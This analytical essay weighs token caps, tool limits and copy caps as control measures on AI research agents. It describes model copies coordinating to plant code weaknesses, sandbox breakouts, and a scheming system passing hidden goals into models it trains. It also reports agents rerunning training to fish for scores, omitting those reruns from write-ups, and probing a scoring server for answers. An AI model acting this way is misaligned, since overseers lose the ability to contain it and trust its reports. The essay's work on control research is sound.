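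Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices. Each session might leave the same small weakness in the project's code, predicting that the others will too. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time could miss the pattern, so someone also has to examine the finished project as a whole. Splitting the work protects mainly against plans that need a long, connected effort, because some harm, such as a falsified result, fits easily into one piece.

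### Whether tool limits do better

Tool limits can prevent a dangerous task while still allowing research, even when both take the same amount of time. Suppose an agent is testing a lie detector, a method for telling from a model's internal activity whether the model is being deceptive. The agent needs a small model, some test questions and a few hours of chip time. To attack a company, it would also need a connection to that company's network. The experiment doesn't require that connection, so withholding it doesn't hinder the research. If every route to the catastrophe requires the connection, D₁ is zero and S has no upper limit.

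Zero Energy suggests that withholding network access would reduce danger more than withholding hacking software. Both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired the tools they needed, so removing hacking software from their sandbox would probably have achieved little. Without a route to the network, they would have had only the sandbox itself to attack.

The strength of the sandbox therefore limits how much more a tool restriction can reduce danger than usefulness. If a model that tries to break out succeeds once in 100 attempts, the restriction can't reduce danger by more than a factor of about 100. In the invented example, it would lower the dangerous plan's chance of success from 40% to 0.4%, which is still four times too high. A second barrier that also fails once in 100 attempts would lower the chance to 0.004%, but only if the two barriers fail independently.

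Token caps can serve the more modest purpose of protecting the sandbox, rather than blocking a catastrophe directly. The developer can set the cap below the number of tokens a breakout would need. Improving the sandbox then allows a higher cap, and so more research, because a breakout takes longer. A badly configured sandbox, like those that let models reach the internet in 2026, may fail so quickly that any cap low enough to prevent a breakout would also prevent useful research.

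### When the research is on AI itself

AI research is the hardest case for tool limits, because the research and an attack can need the same permissions. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how people might lose control of AI by using it to automate AI development. It considers a highly capable system that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Such a system might pass those goals on to the models it helps build. It might not have to break into anything, since influencing how new models learn could be part of its job.

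| Alignment task | Access it needs | What the same access makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the plan for an experiment | Text only | Misleading advice |
| Test a lie detector on a small model | A sandbox and some chip time | False results |
| Write examples to teach the next model honesty | A route into that model's training data | Passing on hidden goals |
| Repair the code that trains the next model | Write access to that code | Weakening the model's safety training |

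Tool limits work well when an agent is criticising plans or testing small models, because its work can't affect a powerful model unless a person decides to use it. When the agent is writing training data or repairing training code, tool limits reduce usefulness about as much as they reduce danger. Withholding access to the training data prevents both the harm and the research.

Changing what the agent delivers can make some of this work safer. The agent could test on a small model which kinds of examples teach honesty and report the results, instead of writing training data for the next model. People, or an AI that the developer has better reason to trust, would then write the examples. The agent might still mislead them about what works, but it couldn't hide anything in thousands of documents that nobody had read.

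Tool limits are also poor at separating alignment research from research that makes AI more capable. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an online essay, gives the example of teaching AI systems what people want by showing them how people behave. This may require a very deep understanding of how people work, which would be useful for much else. The essay also points out that making a system do what its owner wants makes it more capable in one sense.

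A small allowance of chip time prevents an agent from training a frontier model, but not from helping someone else train one. Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, expects capabilities researchers to cope with compute shortages partly by running experiments on small models and extrapolating to larger ones. The same sandbox that lets an agent test a lie detector would let it look for a faster training method. Preventing that depends on people checking which experiments the agent runs and who receives the results.

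### A throttled strong model or a weaker one

If a cap only made a strong model as capable as a weaker one, the developer might as well use the weaker model without a cap. Comparing the two requires knowing how many more tokens a model must use after training to make up for less computation during training. Ruiloba Portilla estimated this from scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70% with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many, to reach the same score.

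Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, although the two token counts give 14. A rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) implies a factor of about 27, and an earlier study by Villalobos and Atkinson put it between 10 and 100. If a weaker model needs 10 million tokens for a task, a model with ten times the training might therefore need between 100,000 and 1 million.

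Using fewer tokens can also save money. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only about 1.4 times as many weights for each token. If the larger model needed a fourteenth as many tokens as the smaller one, it would do the same work with roughly a tenth of the computation.

Two models with the same score on one benchmark may differ greatly on others. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much as gpt-oss-20b from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. A token cap may therefore reduce a strong model's performance most on difficult work, the main reason for wanting such a model.

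A strong model under a tight token cap can still do whatever it does quickly. GPT-6 Astra solves most problems in one competition mathematics set without writing out its reasoning, and a model like that might spot a flaw in an experiment's design within a few hundred tokens. A weaker model might miss the flaw even after reading the design a hundred times. But the capped model also keeps its knowledge of dangerous methods and its ability to slip a subtle error into its advice. A weaker model with plenty of tokens is better suited to long, routine work that it understands.

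A throttled strong model is therefore the better option when the research needs brief expert judgement and a catastrophe would need a long series of actions. A weaker model is safer when the main danger comes from what the model knows or from quick deception.

Removing a token cap is also much easier than making a weaker model strong. Changing a setting can restore the capped model's full capability immediately, while giving a weaker model the same capability may take another large training run. Extra tokens can make up part of the difference, but Ruiloba Portilla found that their benefits eventually levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training did better at any token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly says that training and inference compute can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

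GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that this ceiling is valuable but hard to rely on. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The difference between a weaker model and a throttled one matters more if the weights are stolen. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that stolen weights are worth less when a model needs a lot of inference compute, because the thief still has to pay for it. This offers little protection against a thief who wants to do only a few tasks, such as learning how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and can spend heavily on each. If a weaker model can't cause a catastrophe, its developer can make an intrinsic safety argument that still holds after theft, when a token cap would no longer apply.

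### Why weaker models may stay important

Greenblatt gives several reasons why models as capable as those of May 2025 might still matter once much stronger ones exist. One is that developers may be unable to build much stronger models that they are confident aren't scheming. Greenblatt expects the best trusted models to be a lot more capable than those of 2025, but thinks it's plausible that they won't be, especially if powerful AI arrives soon.

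Some alignment experiments need a model that researchers can trust. To test a method for detecting hidden bad aims, they might train such aims into one copy of a model and check whether the method can tell it from an unaltered copy. If the original model already had bad aims, the comparison would be worthless. Throttling can't solve this because it leaves a model's aims unchanged. Researchers might also look for deliberate underperformance by checking whether an ability stops improving in larger models when the trend in smaller ones suggests it should keep improving. That only works if they can trust the results from the smaller models.

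Saving compute is another reason to experiment on weaker models. Greenblatt expects that AI will eventually do much of the work of designing and running experiments, so the compute to run them may become scarcer than the labour. In one of his examples, a strong AI uses 1,000 forward passes (single runs of its network) to set up an experiment that takes a million passes. If ten times as much planning would produce an equally valuable experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute, the total would fall by a factor of 50, from about a million passes to the equivalent of 20,000. Greenblatt acknowledges that real choices won't be this simple, and that extra planning can't always recover the value of a larger experiment.

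A laboratory could therefore use a strong model to plan experiments and a weaker, trusted one to run them. The strong model would exchange only text with the researchers, so it would not need chips for experiments or a connection to the systems that run them. The weaker model would have access to both and could check each plan before running it, although it might miss a flaw that the strong model had hidden well. Designing smaller experiments takes more thought, so a tight token cap would make the strong model less useful. Strict limits on its tools and a looser limit on its tokens would suit this work better.

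## What throttling costs in research output

Premise 5 is that the research that remains possible after throttling is worth having, and worth more than what a weaker model could produce without limits. Throttling reduces research output in three ways. Some projects become impossible because the agent can't get the data, the chips or the long stretch of connected work they need. Others still succeed but take longer. And when a developer splits a project into pieces that fit under a cap, people have to spend time joining them.

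How much throttling reduces research output depends on what agents achieve with generous resources. Several experiments in 2026 tested this, and the results depended heavily on whether the research problem came with a score.

### Research with a score to improve

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

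PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, c is the score the strong model reaches after training on correct answers, and s is its score with the method under test. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it does after training on correct answers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own sandbox and could train small models, share findings and code with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 of compute and model access.

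Part of that success was specific to the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 when the researchers tried it on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

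The experiment varied how the agents worked together, but not how many resources they could use. Agents that were each given a different, deliberately vague starting direction progressed much faster than agents that chose their own, which soon settled on the same few ideas. The undirected team still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline. Capping the number of copies may reduce research output only slightly if the extra copies would only have duplicated each other's work.

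In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Without one, agents would run a quick, small experiment before committing to a long one. Splitting projects could do similar harm, because a developer who makes an agent stop for approval at set stages imposes a similar workflow.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For all ten, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents passed the best human proposal after an average of 6.4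 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries.

These agents already worked under something like throttling. Each began every attempt in a fresh session, relied on a memory file and a shared forum, and could train the model for only about 30 minutes on one chip. They still made steady progress, but they proposed very few methods that used reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit on chip time.

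Another of their results counts against premise 5. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If a weaker model can do this, a developer has little reason to run a dangerous one for research whose results can be scored. The case for using a throttled strong model then depends on problems that weaker models can't solve.

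### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and had an agent write its own paper on each. One question, from researchers at AISI, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model's data has changed since training. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for chips, and access to the open web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

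They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was weak. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing tests, and the agent working on personas stopped exploring after five hours, though it had planned to spend at least 36. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

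More resources would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. Halving the budget would not have made the original two papers worse, but only because they had so little value to begin with.

Less reasoning made the work worse. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them for outside review. The researchers tentatively conclude that more reasoning within each call might help, while more time or money would not change much. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a developer who has to save tokens should cut the project's total token budget before cutting the reasoning in each call.

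A software fault also accidentally tested memory limits. It reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each reset lost some of what the agent had built up. The two papers did not differ in quality, but both failed and they covered different subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence that memory limits do little harm.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored test by Epoch AI that also required a new idea. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to invent a training method to rival one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. That result may understate the model's underlying ability, because Kirgis and colleagues mention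 that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. People therefore had to check every result, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

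### The missing measurement

To estimate how much research a token cap would prevent, a developer needs to know how much alignment research the same agent produces at several token budgets. No published experiment seems to have measured this. The closest substitute is the record of how scores rose during the runs by Chen and colleagues.

On average, those agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The team also ran two week-long projects on larger models, using twelve agents with eight chips each. In one, the score rose from 17.1 after a day to 21.6 at the end of the week. In the other, it reached 38.7 on the third day, and 112 further submissions failed to improve on it.

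If a shorter run progressed like the start of a long one, cutting its length by three quarters would lower the score by about a fifth. The loss in real alignment might be smaller. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the rankings for two of the faults. A mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner on deception, and on prompt injection it produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. They audited only four methods per fault, so they don't know whether the benefits level off.

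They also removed parts of the setup one at a time while agents worked on sycophancy. After 150 methods, the full setup had achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement. Without the forum where agents saw one another's results, it achieved 17.1%. Without the internet, it achieved 29.4% with a stored review of the literature and 20.7% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these figures do. At most, they suggest that working offline does not severely harm this kind of research.

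A ban on certain methods had a much larger effect. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, achieved at most 6.0% of the possible improvement, compared with 26.4% for unrestricted agents. One of the restricted teams tried more methods than any other team and still came last. Extra attempts did not make up for the banned methods, so a developer choosing limits should worry more about ruling out whole approaches than about reducing the number of attempts.

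### The price of splitting a project

The earlier power law gives a rough price for splitting a project. If a task that takes a person h hours needs a·h^k tokens, then n equal pieces need

n · a · (h/n)^k = n^(1−k) · a·h^k

so splitting multiplies the token bill by n^(1−k). The table applies this to a 40-hour project. The last column assumes that a person spends 15 minutes on each handover, however long the piece.

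| Division of the project | Token bill if k = 0.7 | If k = 1.0 | If k = 1.7 | Human time on handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of 40 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 4 pieces of 10 hours | 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 45 minutes |
| 8 pieces of 5 hours | 1.9 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 40 pieces of 1 hour | 3.0 | 1 | 0.08 | 9 hours 45 minutes |

AISI's fitted exponent for how token use grows with task length ranges from 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.7, forty one-hour tasks use three times as many tokens as one forty-hour task, and at 1.0 they use the same number. AISI's plain-language figures imply an exponent of about 1.7, at which splitting the work would use about a thirteenth of the tokens. This saving requires a project that consists of forty separate one-hour tasks. Usually somebody has to work out how to divide the project, which can be the hardest part of the research.

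The formula also leaves out the notes that each new session has to read. Suppose a one-hour piece takes a million tokens and the notes are 20,000 tokens. Reading them once adds 2%, but rereading them on each of 50 calls adds another million tokens and doubles the total.

Human time is probably the more serious cost. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour for each agent's model use and $150 an hour for researchers. At those rates, running an agent for forty hours would cost about $160, and the researchers' time on handovers for forty pieces would cost nearly $1,500.

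Handovers also limit how much research each person can oversee. If a piece contains L hours of work and its handover takes r hours, one hour of human time supports at most L/r hours of research. With one-hour pieces and 15-minute handovers, that is four hours. Tightening the token cap lowers this limit because it shortens the pieces. With the exponent of 0.60 from the earlier hacking example, halving the cap reduces both the length of the longest piece and the amount of research each person can oversee by about a third.

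### What a cap on copies leaves

A large AI company could run many copies of a research model. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 tokens do as much research as a person does in one second, and that the company can generate 20 million tokens a second. Its output would then equal that of 200,000 researchers working day and night. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the company would need 400,000 copies to produce this much. A cap of 1,000 copies would reduce the output to that of 500 researchers, and a cap of 100 would reduce it to that of 50.

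The figure of 100 tokens may be far too low for long projects. It fits AISI's plain-language estimate for a one-minute task, but not its estimate for a week-long task. A billion tokens for 40 hours of work is about 7,000 tokens per second of human time. At that rate, the company's 20 million tokens a second would equal fewer than 3,000 researchers, and a hundred copies would do less work than one researcher.

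The weak-to-strong experiment offers a rough check on the two assumptions. Its nine copies would equal 4.5 researchers under the generous assumption and about a fifteenth of a researcher under the other. They beat two people who had worked for a week, so the generous assumption may be closer to the truth for problems whose results can be scored. For open-ended research, the agents' rejected papers suggest that extra copies would mostly have produced more rejected papers.

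### When extra labour stops helping

A cap on copies does not reduce research output if the extra copies would have had to wait for chips. Suppose each of the 200,000 researchers needed 3,000 GPU-hours a week, as much as Epoch AI gave each model for its whole project. Together they would need about 3.6 million chips running nonstop. A company with 100,000 chips for experiments could supply 5,600 of the researchers. The limit is much looser for small experiments, since the same chips could run 200,000 of Chen and colleagues' half-hour training sessions every hour.

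Slowing the model also delays a project less when much of the time is spent waiting for experiments. In a 40-hour project, for example, the agent might think for four hours and spend the other 36 waiting for training runs. At half the usual speed, the thinking takes eight hours and the project takes 44. At a tenth of the speed, the project takes 76 hours, less than twice as long. A project of only reading and writing would take ten times as long at that speed.

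A company can run out of time to check results before it runs out of chips. Suppose the company in the example has 50 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on AI research. If a 40-hour project takes three hours to check, they can check 500 projects a week. About 240 copies of the AI would produce that many if a second of human work takes 100 tokens, or about 16,500 copies if it takes 7,000. The company has enough chips to run 400,000. It could therefore cap copies at a small fraction of that number without losing any research that its staff would have checked.

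Three hours per project may be optimistic. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which Fable mixed real improvements with ways around the rules. People had to do substantial regrading to separate the two. But Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have needed to find those solutions themselves.

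None of them had predicted how the agents would cheat, though. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to learn the correct answers. Limiting submissions to the scoring server stopped this only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A limit that strict would have deprived honest research of feedback, and people would still have needed to inspect the results. Under any practical limit, the agents cheated in the same ways but used their submissions more carefully.

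AI reviewers could take on some of the checking. Chen and colleagues used one to approve code before training and another to search for cheating afterwards, and they confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. But an AI reviewer that misses a subtle fault gives people false confidence, and nobody knows how many faults it misses.

### Work that people can only judge by thinking

Carlsmith divides alignment research into empirical work, which resembles ordinary science, and conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. For example, testing whether a lie detector works on a new model is empirical, but deciding whether lie detectors would still work on a model that had learned to deceive itself is largely conceptual, at least until someone builds such a model. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research, because people have a good record of evaluating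 science. He thinks conceptual research will be harder to automate, because careful thought alone is a weak check and human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

He also distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. A researcher who reads a trusted colleague's argument knows that the colleague was trying to get it right. Evidence of this is harder to get for an AI, so the argument itself needs closer scrutiny.

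Recent models remain weak at work of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

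Empirical and conceptual research suffer from different limits. Empirical work needs chips and permission to run code, but it is relatively easy to split across sessions, because an experiment often has a natural stopping point and a later session can use its result without remembering anything else. Conceptual work needs hardly any tools, and a model that can only exchange text with a researcher can do most of it. But a long argument is hard to divide, because a change near the end may undermine an assumption near the beginning. A tight cap on tokens or memory could therefore make some conceptual projects impossible.

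This creates a difficulty for premise 5. Weaker models already do well on research that can be scored, so the strongest reason to use a throttled strong model is for work that requires judgement. People are least able to check that work, and a model with bad aims could most easily mislead them there. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. A developer following that order could start with weaker, more trusted models, then bring in a throttled strong model after finding better ways to judge its output.

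### Falling behind less cautious rivals

A company loses more from a delay when other companies don't delay too. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, so the limits set by chips and human checking may be further off than the examples above suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so this is hard for outsiders to judge.

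Suppose a cautious developer stops advancing its models when a rival would need six months to catch up at the old pace. If the rival now moves twice as fast, it catches up in three months. If throttling halves the output of the developer's alignment research, the developer gets only as much done in those three months as it would in a month and a half without throttling. That loss counts against throttling only if the developer could have run the model safely without limits. If it couldn't, the fair comparison is with what a weaker model would have achieved in the same three months.

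The worst arrangement would be for a developer to try to keep up by throttling only its alignment research while AI speeds up the rest of the company. Carlsmith warns that AI labour could rapidly improve capabilities while safety work still depends on slow, scarce people. Tight limits on alignment assistants alone would help to bring this about, and would leave the same dangerous model running elsewhere without those limits.

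In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a slowdown is most valuable when models are close to becoming dangerous, because researchers can then study the risks directly and get the most help from AI. But staying at that stage without doing useful work could make matters worse, since it gives thieves longer to steal the weights. Pressure to abandon a limit also grows with the gap between what the limit allows and what would otherwise be possible. For a throttled model, that gap exists from the first day, and every improvement in scaffolds or hardware widens it.

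felipecalerof proposes adjustable limits on the computation that AI companies use for internal research, with a hard cap at the top and a rising tax below it. Under rules like these, a company that throttled its research agents would lose less ground, because its rivals would have to slow down too.
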